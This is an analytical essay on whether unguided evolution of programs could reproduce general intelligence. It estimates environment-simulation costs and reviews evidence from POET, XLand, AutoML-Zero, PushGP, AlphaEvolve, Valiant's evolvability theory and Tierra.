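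Some large reductions in computation would be possible without guided search. A computer can store its best program exactly, whereas organisms need selection just to keep harmful mutations from eroding what they already have. Shortening each test from a 20-year lifetime to a single day would also reduce computation by almost four orders of magnitude, although a program might not be able to show how well it learns in a day.

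Leaving out animals that weren't our ancestors would reduce the computation most. Suppose the line from apes to humans had 10,000 members at a time, each with a brain that performed 10^15 FLOP/s. Over six million years, those brains would have performed about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, 50 million times less than the evolution anchor. With ten million members at a time, the total would still be only 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

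Simulating only the line that led to human intelligence would take less computation, but we know which line that is only in hindsight. Someone starting from scratch couldn't tell which of many lines to keep. Other species were also part of the environment in which our ancestors evolved, and simulating that environment takes computation too. If evolution was lucky, correcting for that luck could raise the estimate by several orders of magnitude and cancel much of the saving.

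Cutting the computation by ten orders of magnitude is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that unguided evolution can produce general intelligence with so much left out. The success of present AI doesn't show this, because engineers train neural networks differently. An evolutionary algorithm uses only a measure of how well each program did on a test, while neural network training also uses calculus to work out how to change each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers to reduce the error. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight of the evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3% for this sort of reason. That change is sensible for a forecast of engineered AI, but someone who insists on random variation can't assume the same reduction in computation.

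## What the natural environment contributed

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation inside nervous systems. But nervous systems evolved by interacting with an environment, which evolution got, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, "for free". Anyone who evolves programs has to supply a substitute, which could take anywhere from a negligible to an infeasible amount of computation.

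Earth provided fully detailed physics that works the same way everywhere and at all times. The crow Betty could make a hook because wire bends. In a simulated world, wire bends only if the programmer's physics allows it, so a simulated crow might never be able to discover hooks.

Earth also held a huge number of other species, all evolving at once. When foxes get faster, they catch rabbits that used to be safe. Once only the faster rabbits are left to breed, rabbits become harder for the foxes to catch. Nobody had to devise that challenge or judge whether the foxes were ready for it. Because Earth has many habitats, a lineage could also develop abilities in one place and later use them in another, as our ancestors did when their fins evolved into limbs.

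### Neurons need something to respond to

Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that simulating neurons requires also simulating whatever stimulates them. To predict what a worm's neurons do next, we need to know what the worm is touching and smelling. That depends on where it has just crawled, which depends on what its neurons did a moment ago. The simulation therefore has to alternate between brain and world at every step.

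Sempere compares this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world in which intelligence can evolve may take a great deal.

Recorded stimuli wouldn't solve the problem, because a recording doesn't respond to what the animal does. A commenter in the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* points out that the recording would have to be something like a giant lookup table with an entry for every action the animal might try.

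Jennifer Lin makes a broader version of the objection. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thinks that rerunning evolution would take at least three things besides simulated neurons:

- a complex environment that resembles Earth over the course of evolution
- a set of possible brain designs as wide as the one that evolution searched
- simulated bodies, or at least senses and limbs, to connect the brains to the environment

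Lin doesn't expect simulating the environment to be a technological obstacle, given how good virtual reality already is, but she thinks it could account for a significant share of the total computation. She doesn't say how large that share would be or how detailed the environment would have to be.

The set of brain designs, which nobody can yet define, may be the hardest of these to supply. If the set contains no generally intelligent designs or is too large to search, a run could use as much computation as evolution did and still fail to find one. A commenter on Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) interprets her as giving this problem about a 50% chance of being real, and he gives it 5%. He admits that the difference is a matter of intuition.

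### From one small world to every atom

Sempere uses the video game Minecraft as an example of a small world. Its recommended hardware can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the length of time in Cotra's estimate, it would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 trillion times less than the evolution anchor.

Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that simulating Earth's atmosphere for the same period would take at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They multiplied the full speed of a supercomputer by 10^16 seconds, though they acknowledged that a simulation doesn't have to run in real time. That supercomputer simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using about 4 × 10^16 operations, or 5 × 10^11 per simulated second. Simulating a whole planet's atmosphere therefore takes about as much computation as running Minecraft, because weather models divide the air into cells that are typically kilometres across.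 Animals could not evolve in such a simulation, because cells that large cannot represent anything small enough for them to eat.

These totals are also for a single world, and Cotra's estimate assumes 10^21 animals alive at any time. If they all shared one Minecraft-like world, the simulation could perform only one operation per animal every 63 years. Giving each animal its own world instead would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the evolution anchor.

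A commenter in the same discussion suggests allocating computing power by area instead. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres. If every 10-metre square had a computer performing 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card, all the squares together would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. That is half of what Cotra allows for the animals' neurons, so the total would rise only from 10^41 to 1.5 × 10^41 FLOP. The commenter adds that a simulation could save computation by concentrating on places where there are animals. Sempere doubts that the squares can be kept so separate, because animals and objects would keep crossing the boundaries. He also worries that the world would become inconsistent if the simulation used less computation for the empty parts.

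| Environment | FLOP/s | Total over 10^16 seconds | Compared with the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 20 trillion times smaller |
| One such world for each of 10^10 human-sized animals | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^37 | 2,000 times smaller |
| A graphics card for every 10-metre square | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 | Half |
| One Minecraft-like world for each of 10^21 animals | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times larger |
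| Every atom, at one operation a second | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times larger |

Whether simulating the environment adds much computation depends largely on the size of the brain living in it. On Cotra's figures, a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so a private Minecraft world would add only 0.05% to the computation needed to simulate a person. A worm's nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s, so the same world would take 50 million times as much computation as the worm. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of worms and other tiny animals, for which leaving out the environment could cause the largest error.

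Cotra observes in her report that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games do, and she thinks it unlikely that the computation needed for environments will have to grow faster than that needed for the programs. This is reasonable for programs with large brains, but it doesn't hold for worms.

But a worm has no use for most of what Minecraft computes. Over 90% of the computing power in Sempere's figure belongs to the graphics card, which draws pictures for a human player, and most worms can barely see. Worms could also share a simulated world. If 50 million of them shared each Minecraft-like world, the worlds would take no more computing power than the worms' neurons. At the density Cotra's figures imply, 50 million worms live in about 25 square metres of soil. A sensible simulation therefore seems more likely to increase the anchor by a small factor than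 by a factor of 50 million.

The figure of 10^60 FLOP comes from the blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which argues that neurons have no special role in evolution. According to the post, neural activity has a special role in learning because it changes the brain that does the learning. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's neural activity matters only insofar as it affects how many offspring the animal leaves. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather, so the post concludes that a true upper bound has to include all of them, down to the molecules.

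The post assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows each atom one operation a second. This gives 10^44 atoms and 10^60 operations, although the post prints 10^40 and 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo. The corrected total is still far too low for a real molecular simulation. Chemists usually advance such simulations in steps of about 10^−15 seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75.

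Selection acts on whole animals, as the post says, but that doesn't mean a simulation has to include their atoms. A heart affects fitness through how well it pumps, which a few numbers can describe. An animal never interacts with the inside of most rocks. The 10^60 figure is a poor guide to what a copy of evolution would need, though it is a useful reminder of how much the natural environment provided.

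Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the simplest world in which general intelligence could evolve, and made little progress. They considered simulating only as much detail as an animal's senses can detect, but microorganisms and other species that our ancestors couldn't perceive also influenced their evolution. They also noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose of the evolution anchor, which is supposed to rest on what evolution actually took rather than on speculation about what might be enough.

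### Designed tests or natural surroundings

Shulman and Bostrom, following Shane Legg, think the best environment would be quite unlike nature. A test can reward intelligence directly, rather than fast reflexes or good eyesight, and can often measure a program's ability in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate an animal's whole life. Programs have already been developed in abstract settings, such as simple games and theorem provers, where simulating the environment takes almost no computation.

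Designed tests are also less noisy than natural selection. In nature, a falling branch may kill the cleverest animal in a population before it breeds. Cotra, again quoted in the forum discussion, expects that artificial environments could give much cleaner tests of the behaviour we want. An experimenter can put every candidate through the same situations and repeat them as often as needed.

A sceptic would reply that a test selects only for what its designer thought to measure. Our ancestors' environment selected for abilities that probably nobody would have listed in advance, such as remembering which group members repay favours. If general intelligence developed out of hundreds of such abilities, a designer who didn't know which ones mattered could easily leave out an essential one.

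Tests also reward behavior that their designers didn't intend. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe how some of Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which were supposed to evolve ways of moving quickly, instead became tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. Sims's test measured only speed, whereas natural selection would soon have eliminated the towers because falling over is little use for finding food or escaping predators.

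Selection for a limited set of tasks can produce abilities that go well beyond them, such as the human ability to learn to read or drive. The designer of a test series might therefore not need to foresee every use of intelligence, as long as the problems were varied enough to favor general learning over a collection of tricks. Nobody has shown how varied they would have to be.

Evolving the programs in the real world would avoid the need to design a simulated environment. Shulman and Bostrom mention doing this by giving the programs robot bodies. But robots can't grow up or gain experience faster than real time, so the run would lose the speed that makes computers attractive.

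Yampolskiy argues that rich enough artificial environments already exist. He points out that self-modifying computer viruses spread across the internet, and he claims that virtual worlds like Second Life are more complex than the early Earth was. But most of the internet's complexity has no effect on which viruses survive. A virus can spread without processing the text of the web pages on the computers it infects. Self-modifying viruses mostly change their appearance to avoid detection, using routines that their programmers wrote. The internet does select for evading detection, but that falls far short of selecting for general intelligence.

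Second Life has a different drawback, because people supply most of what makes it interesting. They build its objects and control its characters, and they can't do that a million times faster. A sped-up copy without them would be a mostly empty landscape with simple physics.

Yampolskiy's claim is more plausible for learning than for unguided evolution. Language models show that a program can learn a great deal from internet text. But people wrote that text, and language models don't learn from it by random variation.

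### Systems that make their own tasks

A computer can also generate tasks during a run, so nobody has to design them all in advance or simulate a planet. Wang, Lehman and colleagues tried this in 2019 with POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. POET keeps a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker, and starts with nearly flat ground. From time to time it copies a course and randomly changes the stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness of the ground. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favours those that differ most from earlier ones. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

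POET produced walkers for courses that the same learning method couldn't solve from scratch. It also solved courses on which a more direct approach, making the obstacles steadily harder until they matched the target, failed. In one case, a walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the copy returned to flat ground, it walked better than the original.

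This is some evidence against relying on a planned series of tests, since few designers would use stumps to teach walking on flat ground. It is also evidence that a simple environment can provide useful variety, because POET's world is only a two-dimensional obstacle course. But people wrote the physics, designed the walker's body, chose the kinds of obstacle and decided to reward moving forward. Still, POET is the closest of these systems to unguided evolution, because its learning method tries random changes to each walker's neural network and moves the network towards the ones that scored well.

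In 2021, DeepMind extended the idea to three-dimensional worlds with XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. XLand combines landscapes, objects and goals such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. The training process picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current players. Each player in the final generation took about 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. Without further training, these players could handle many unfamiliar games, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

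XLand is good evidence that varied tasks produce broader abilities than a single task does. But the breadth is limited, because every goal combines relations that people defined in advance. Playing in XLand would never have required language or arithmetic, however long it went on. The players also learned by calculating how to adjust their neural networks, so their success isn't evidence about random variation.

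More recent systems get much of this variety from models trained on human data. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent short programming problems and then solve them, while ordinary software ran the programs to check the answers. On average, the resulting models did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples selected by people. However, the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it invented any problems.

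Other systems learn to simulate the environment itself. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, including how the surroundings respond to an action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, learned from video how worlds look and behave, and it turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore. Its scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. When Google opened a prototype to subscribers in January 2026, it limited each visit to sixty seconds. That is long enough to test whether a program can find its way around a room, but too short to test abilities that depend on a lasting environment, such as that of a crow, which may return for hidden food weeks later.

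Google DeepMind also placed SIMA 2, a game-playing program built on its language model Gemini, in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated. SIMA 2 could follow instructions there. It had first learned from recordings of people playing, and it later improved in other virtual worlds by practising tasks that Gemini set and scored.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested how much a program can learn inside such a model. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned to predict Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside its own predictions. In the real game it found diamonds, a task that can take more than 20,000 actions, but in less than 1% of attempts.

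| System | What people wrote | What it learned from human data | What it generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Physics, body, types of obstacle, score | Nothing | Obstacle courses |
| XLand | Physics, objects, possible relations in goals | Nothing | Landscapes, games and tasks |
| Absolute Zero | Programming language, types of problem | Language and coding ability | Programming problems |
| Genie 3 with SIMA 2 | Scene descriptions | How worlds look and behave; how people play | Scenes, practice tasks and scores |
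| Dreamer 4 | The choice of goals | How Minecraft works and how people play it | Imagined play |

World models may reduce the programming needed, but they don't necessarily reduce the computation. Dreamer 4's model runs in real time on one data-centre graphics chip, which can perform up to about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 2,000 times the capacity of the hardware Sempere gives for Minecraft itself. At that rate, giving each of 10^21 animals its own world would take about 10^52 FLOP.

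Programs could evolve by random variation in a world of this kind, so the process would count as unguided. But the world would contain many things that people had already discovered or made, from tools and buildings to the habits of skilled players. If general intelligence evolved there, it would be partly due to the human intelligence that produced the training data, and biological evolution had no such help.

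## Whether program code can be improved by small random changes

Selection can only choose among the variants that random change produces, however rich the environment is. A complex program can evolve only if a chain of working programs leads to it from a simple one, each differing from the last by a small change and performing at least as well.

Suppose a program allows 1,000 different single edits, and only one is useful. Random edits will find it after about 1,000 attempts, so finding ten such improvements one after another takes about 10,000. If ten edits are instead useful only together, and any smaller set breaks the program, finding them takes about 3 × 10^23 attempts, even if they can be made in any order.

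Changes that make no difference help a population cross such gaps. If the first edit of a pair is harmless, the population can carry it for many generations until the second one appears. So the argument depends on enough steps being harmless, even if some of them aren't improvements.

### Edits and mutations

If a line of code divides a total by a count to get an average, a random edit to one letter of the word "count" makes the line refer to something that doesn't exist, and the program stops. Most programming languages are fragile in this way partly because programmers want them to be, since a program that halts on a misspelling is easier to fix than one that carries on with a wrong number.

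Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets encode only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal. As a result, about a quarter of single-letter changes leave the protein unchanged, and only about 4% cut it short. Many of the rest swap one amino acid for a chemically similar one. Animals also carry two copies of most genes, so a working copy can often compensate for a broken one.

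Genomes can be brittle too. Inserting or deleting one letter in a gene shifts every later triplet, which usually ruins the protein.

Genomes also differ from program code in how they produce their results. A genome doesn't list the measurements of each body part, so if a mutation makes a leg bone grow for longer, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it. One small change therefore produces a longer leg that works. In most software, a comparable change would require a dozen separate edits, and the program might fail until someone had made them all.

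Someone evolving programs could copy this by evolving growth rules that build the program. But then the computer would have to run the growth process for every candidate, and the rules would have to be good. Baum's point about the genome applies here too, since evolution produced the rules of animal development.

### The Wistar dispute

In April 1966, mathematicians and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia to argue about whether random mutation could explain life. Moorhead and Kaplan published the proceedings as *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (1967). Two of the challengers, Murray Eden of MIT and the French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, drew on formal languages and computer programs to question the neo-Darwinian account.

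Eden pointed out that no formal language of the time could tolerate random changes to its sentences, because the changes almost always destroyed the meaning. A protein of 250 amino acids can have about 10^325 sequences, but he estimated that no more than 10^52 protein molecules had ever existed, so evolution could have sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Schützenberger said that if we change a program at random, letter by letter, it jams, and the odds of even finding out what it would compute are below one in 10^1000. According to MacTutor's sympathetic account, *Schützenberger's opposition to Darwinism*, he concluded that chance mutations would need thousands of orders of magnitude more time than life has had.

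Some biologists replied impatiently. C. H. Waddington told Schützenberger that his argument amounted to special creation, which Schützenberger denied. Ernst Mayr thought that the figures in such calculations could be adjusted until they came out right, and was comforted that evolution had occurred. The fact that evolution occurred is a fair reason to distrust the conclusion, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

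The main mistake is leaving out selection. When the writer David Berlinski later revived the point about jamming programs, the biologist H. Allen Orr stressed that Darwinism means random mutation plus natural selection, which is very different from mutation alone. Eden's count has a related problem, because evolution never had to find one particular sequence. The protein cytochrome c differs between humans and yeast at about four in ten positions, yet it does the same job in both. Jason Rosenhouse's *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference* (2022) rejects the mathematicians' challenges and traces their influence on later anti-evolutionist writing.

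None of this shows that programs can evolve. The biologists only needed to defend evolution in nature, but a supporter of program evolution also has to show that code can tolerate random changes.

### How much random change software survives

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs, including 14 production software projects, with more than 150,000 lines of code in total. They called a change neutral if the program still passed all its tests. On average, 36.8% of changes were neutral, and the lowest rate was 21.2%. The result held for several programming languages, and for both source code and the low-level instructions that a processor runs.

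For comparison, Schulte and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16% of one class of mutations are effectively neutral in fruit flies and about 30% in humans and their close relatives. The class excludes mutations equivalent to the original, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for software. But they aren't evidence that code is vastly more fragile than DNA.

If each change has a 36.8% chance of being harmless, a program would need about 2,300 changes without testing before its odds of survival fell to Schützenberger's one in 10^1000. Testing each change keeps the failures from accumulating. Making ten changes at once leaves the program working about once in 22,000 attempts, but making ten harmless changes one at a time, and discarding each one that fails a test, takes about 27 attempts on average.

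However, Schulte and colleagues made less disruptive changes than Schützenberger had in mind. They deleted, copied or swapped existing pieces of code, such as whole statements, and never altered single characters or wrote anything new. This avoids most spelling and punctuation errors. Some of the neutral changes may also have broken something that the tests didn't check. But Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation between neutrality and how much of the code the tests covered, so untested damage is less likely to explain the whole result.

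The larger problem is that a change can be harmless without improving the program. Schulte and colleagues did find that neutral changes can be useful. They planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, and then ran a test they had held back. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. But a good program with a planted bug is only a small change away from working. People wrote the rest of each program, and the experiment doesn't show that random changes could have built it.

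### Programs evolved from scratch

The first serious attempt to build programs through random changes went badly. In 1958, Richard Friedberg of IBM described a simulated computer, nicknamed Herman, whose program consisted of 64 instructions of 14 bits each. A teaching routine ran the program repeatedly and checked one bit of the output. A learning routine gave credit to the instructions in use when a run succeeded, and occasionally replaced instructions at random. The tasks were very simple, such as copying a bit from one place to another.

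Herman did learn some of them. But in 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. The teacher reported only success or failure, so a program that was nearly right scored no better than one that was completely wrong. Most single changes either had no effect on what the program did or changed it completely. Under those conditions, selection has no small improvements to build on, and trying variants of a bad program works less well than starting again with a very different one.

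Becker and Gottschlich (2017), in *AI Programmer*, gave programs credit for output that was close to correct. They used a language with only eight instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, print and loop. Their fitness function awarded each printed character up to 256 points, depending on how close its numerical code was to the target's. Printing "g" where the target is "h" earns 255 points, so a program's score rises with each one-unit step toward the right letter.

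Even so, the results are erratic:

| Evolved program | Generations |
|---|---|
| Prints "hi" | 5,700 |
| Prints "Hi!" | 1,219,400 |
| Prints "hello world" | 580,900 |
| Prints "Keep Calm Keep Coding" | 21,400 |
| Prints "I love all humans" | 6,057,200 |
| Reverses any text | 2,600 |
| Adds two numbers | 92,400 |

The sentence about loving humans took ten hours on an ordinary computer. Longer text did not always take more work, since "Keep Calm Keep Coding" is longer than that sentence but took less than 1/200 as many generations. Becker and Gottschlich also tried an extended language with instructions that set a cell directly to a multiple of 16, which puts printable characters within a few steps. This kind of change could easily matter more than the length of the text.

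The program for "hi" contained mismatched brackets, a syntax error that would normally stop it from running. It succeeded because the interpreter reached the error only after the program had printed its text. People had made the language more tolerant of errors, which made it easier to evolve programs in.

Becker and Gottschlich had to give the evolutionary search more help as the tasks got harder. To evolve a program that chose between three replies, they awarded extra points for using more memory cells and deducted points for reusing the same print command. These scoring rules describe some features of a good solution, and at some point writing the fitness function becomes as much work as writing the program.

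In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran a much more ambitious experiment at Google, trying to evolve a complete machine-learning algorithm (a program that learns from examples) from basic mathematical operations. The programs started empty. Mutations inserted or removed a random instruction, altered one part of an instruction, or replaced all the instructions in a section of the program. At each step, the computer picked ten programs at random, added a mutated copy of the best one to the population, and discarded the oldest program.

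Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, from addition to matrix multiplication, and deliberately left out calculus and anything specific to machine learning. The largest experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days. At the reported 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second for each process, that is roughly 10^13 programs.

The task was to tell two kinds of tiny picture apart, such as cats and trucks. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network designed by people and 77.7% for a still simpler method. It had evolved several techniques that researchers already knew, including adding noise to its inputs and combining the settings it had passed through during training.

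Evolution did better than random search because selection let it build on partial successes. In a simpler version of the problem, only one random program in ten million beat a standard method, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. Its lead grew as the problems got harder. On one type of problem, random search found nothing, while evolution produced a small neural network and the procedure for training it. In that experiment, however, Real and colleagues had limited the operations to those a neural network needs.

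This is the best evidence that random changes to code can add up to something useful. It also depended on a number of human choices:

- Every program had three sections, for setting up, predicting and learning, and the surrounding software ran them in the right order.
- The software put each picture in a fixed place in memory and read the answer from another.
- The operations handled whole lists and tables of numbers, which are the natural materials of a neural network.
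- Any sequence of instructions would run, so mutations could not cause syntax errors.
- People tuned how the search itself worked, for instance by abandoning weak programs early.

Before the final comparison, Real and colleagues had a computer tune the constants in the best program. They gave the human designs the same total computing power for tuning, so the comparison was fair, but the winning program was no longer purely a product of evolution. The language also had no loops, so each layer of a deeper network had to evolve separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge that such choices limit what the search can find.

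If each processor core performed 10^10 operations a second, the experiment used about 4 × 10^19 operations, or a ten-millionth of the number estimated for training Grok 4. Nobody knows how much further the same method would get with ten million times as much computation.

### What plain genetic programming can do now

Researchers in genetic programming now test their systems on standard sets of tasks, such as PSB2, which has 25 tasks from coding competitions and programming courses. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) ran a system called PushGP on all 25. The system started each task from random programs and was given only examples of inputs and correct outputs. Each run had 1,000 programs and up to 1,200 generations. A task counted as solved if at least one run in a hundred produced a program that passed 2,000 new tests.

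PushGP solved 17 of the 25 tasks. It solved Fizz Buzz, a classic exercise, in 82 of 100 runs, and the task of finding the middle character of a word in 75. But it solved six of the 17 tasks in three or fewer of its 100 runs. It never produced a program that could reverse only the words of five or more letters in a sentence. With 50 examples per task instead of 200, it solved 14 tasks.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which solved 15 tasks from examples alone and 18 when also given a written description. Together, PushGP and GPT-4o solved 23. So evolution solved some tasks that GPT-4o didn't, though much stronger models have appeared since.

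Much of PushGP's success comes from features that make code easier to evolve. Its language, Push, skips an instruction whose inputs are missing instead of stopping. PushGP chooses parents by their results on individual test cases rather than their total score, so a program that handles one difficult case can survive even if it fails most of the others. An earlier study solved 13 of the tasks with the standard form of this method. By 2022, using only a random sample of the cases in each generation had raised that number to 17, where it remained in 2025.

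A competent programmer could do most of these small exercises in minutes, so they don't meet Yampolskiy's one-hour standard. Yampolskiy also quotes a review of the field which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops. Random changes can improve code when the language tolerates them and the scoring gives partial credit, but nobody has yet used them to go from small exercises to large programs.

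### Limits from theory

In 2009, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a mathematical account of what evolution can achieve, which treats evolution as a form of learning. An organism faces situations, each described by n yes-or-no facts, and each situation has a best response of either +1 or −1. The organism's score is its response multiplied by the best response, averaged over all situations. An organism that is always right scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0 on average.

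Each generation has a limited number of mutants, which are compared in a limited number of situations. If some mutants do noticeably better, one of them takes over. Otherwise, a neutral mutant takes over. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to a perfect score for every function in the class, from any starting point, with the numbers of generations, mutants and situations growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

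If all situations are equally common, rules such as "respond when A, B and C all hold" are evolvable. An organism that checks for A and B does better than one that checks only for A, so selection can build the rule in steps. Parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of the facts in a chosen set are true, are not evolvable. Any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all situations, so every wrong parity rule does no better than guessing, even one that correctly includes or excludes 99 of 100 facts. With 100 facts there are about 10^30 possible rules, and no sign of which are close to the right one.

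Someone who knew algebra could work out the same rule from little more than 100 examples by treating them as equations. So guided reasoning can easily solve some problems that selection can't solve in any reasonable time.

It isn't clear that intelligence is one of the things evolution can't find. Valiant's negative result is about parity rules as a class, and these are unusually hard to find by gradual search. His model also has a single fixed target, whereas in nature the best response changes as other species evolve. And evolution only needs to produce a good learner, which can then work out parity rules for itself, as people do. Valiant's theorems don't show whether the ability to learn can evolve.

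Artem Kaznatcheev studied how long a population can take to reach a local fitness peak, where no single mutation helps, in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) and a 2019 paper. Biologists often assume that a population in an unchanging environment reaches such a peak soon. Kaznatcheev proved that this can be false even in a popular simple model, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on just two others. Some fitness landscapes in this model have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long.

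A population can also take a very long time to reach a peak even when a short path leads there. Kaznatcheev described landscapes with a single peak that is always fewer than n mutations away, where n is the number of genes. A population that takes whichever improvements turn up may still need a number of steps that grows roughly like e raised to the cube root of n. If that formula held exactly, a typical climb with a million genes would take about 10^43 steps, although the shortest path has fewer than a million.

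He also showed that on some landscapes no evolutionary process can reach a peak in feasible time, if a standard but unproven assumption in computer science is correct. Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, built a simulator to study what makes peaks hard to reach on some landscapes and easy to reach on others.

The theorem is about reaching a fitness peak, and the argument for program evolution doesn't depend on reaching one. Fitness rises at every step of an uphill path, however long the path is, so a population could become very capable without ever running out of improvements. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) describes such landscapes as a source of open-ended evolution. But the improvements may be tiny, and the useful ones may come far too late.

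The results are also about the worst case, so they show that hard landscapes exist but not whether a particular programming language has one. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* adds that treating fitness as a single number is already an idealisation. To apply the theory to general intelligence, we'd need to know how changes to a program interact in their effect on intelligence, which nobody has measured.

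### When a language model writes the changes

The most impressive recent programs produced by evolution came from systems that use a language model instead of random mutation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs and their scores. It prompts a version of Gemini with some of these programs to write a better one, tests the result, and adds it to the collection. Among other things, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49.

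The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, applies the idea to a program that writes software. Clune was one of its creators. The program consists of ordinary code wrapped around a language model. It proposes changes to its own code, and each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. After 80 rounds, with the same language model throughout, its success rate on a test made from real software bugs had risen from 20% to 50%.

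Both systems evolve programs by selection from a varied population, but their search is guided, because the changes come from language models trained on an enormous amount of human-written code. These models can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, or make five edits that are useful only together, so they can reach improvements that a random process would not. People also supplied the starting programs and chose the tests. Any successor from 2026 or later in which a model trained on human code writes the changes is also guided search.

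Neither team reported replacing the language model with random mutation and leaving everything else alone, which would be a good way to find out what the model contributes. DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve without the evolutionary loop, without background information in its instructions, and with only a smaller model, and it did worse each time. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse if it couldn't keep its older versions or if the part that proposes changes stayed fixed. These experiments show that the evolutionary loop is useful to a system that already has a language model, but not what the loop could do without one.

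In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and others, then at OpenAI, added up to five bugs to a short program that checks whether an odd number of its four inputs are on. They compared how often a single random mutation and a single change from a language model fixed all the bugs. The success rate of random mutations fell exponentially with each added bug, reaching zero at five. The language model's success rate stayed fairly high until the fifth bug.

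This result is expected if the model can make several coordinated edits at once. But the experiment tests a single jump, while evolution is supposed to work through many small steps. If fixing each bug had raised the score, evolution could have fixed the bugs one at a time. The experiment shows that language models are much better at making several necessary changes at once, but not how often evolving a useful program would require this.

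A full comparison would also have to define equal effort. A large language model might use about 10^14 operations to write one change. On the assumptions above, AutoML-Zero used about a million to create and test a whole program, so random mutation could try a hundred million programs with the computation a language model uses to suggest one change. That advantage could be decisive for tiny programs. It would mostly disappear for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each test involves running a language model on real programming tasks, and a bad mutation needs as much testing as a good one.

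## Why artificial-life systems stop producing novelty

Evolving a simple program into a general intelligence would take an enormous number of improvements, each building on earlier ones, but in artificial-life systems the improvements usually stop. According to Taylor and colleagues, many systems begin with a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. The point after which an evolving system produces little that is new or more complex is called a plateau.

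### Early inventions in Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra hoping to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared within a short time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he released a self-copying program of 80 instructions into 60,000 bytes of memory, which had room for at most 750 copies. The programs competed for memory and processor time while random errors changed them. Within the first 100 million instructions executed, enough for little more than 100,000 births, about a dozen sizes of program coexisted. Some were parasites, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Hosts immune to parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites, groups whose members could copy themselves only together, and cheats that invaded the groups. One lineage shrank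 to 22 instructions. All of these were ways to copy faster or by exploiting other programs. Abilities unrelated to copying did not appear, and Ray placed the results far short of the Cambrian explosion.

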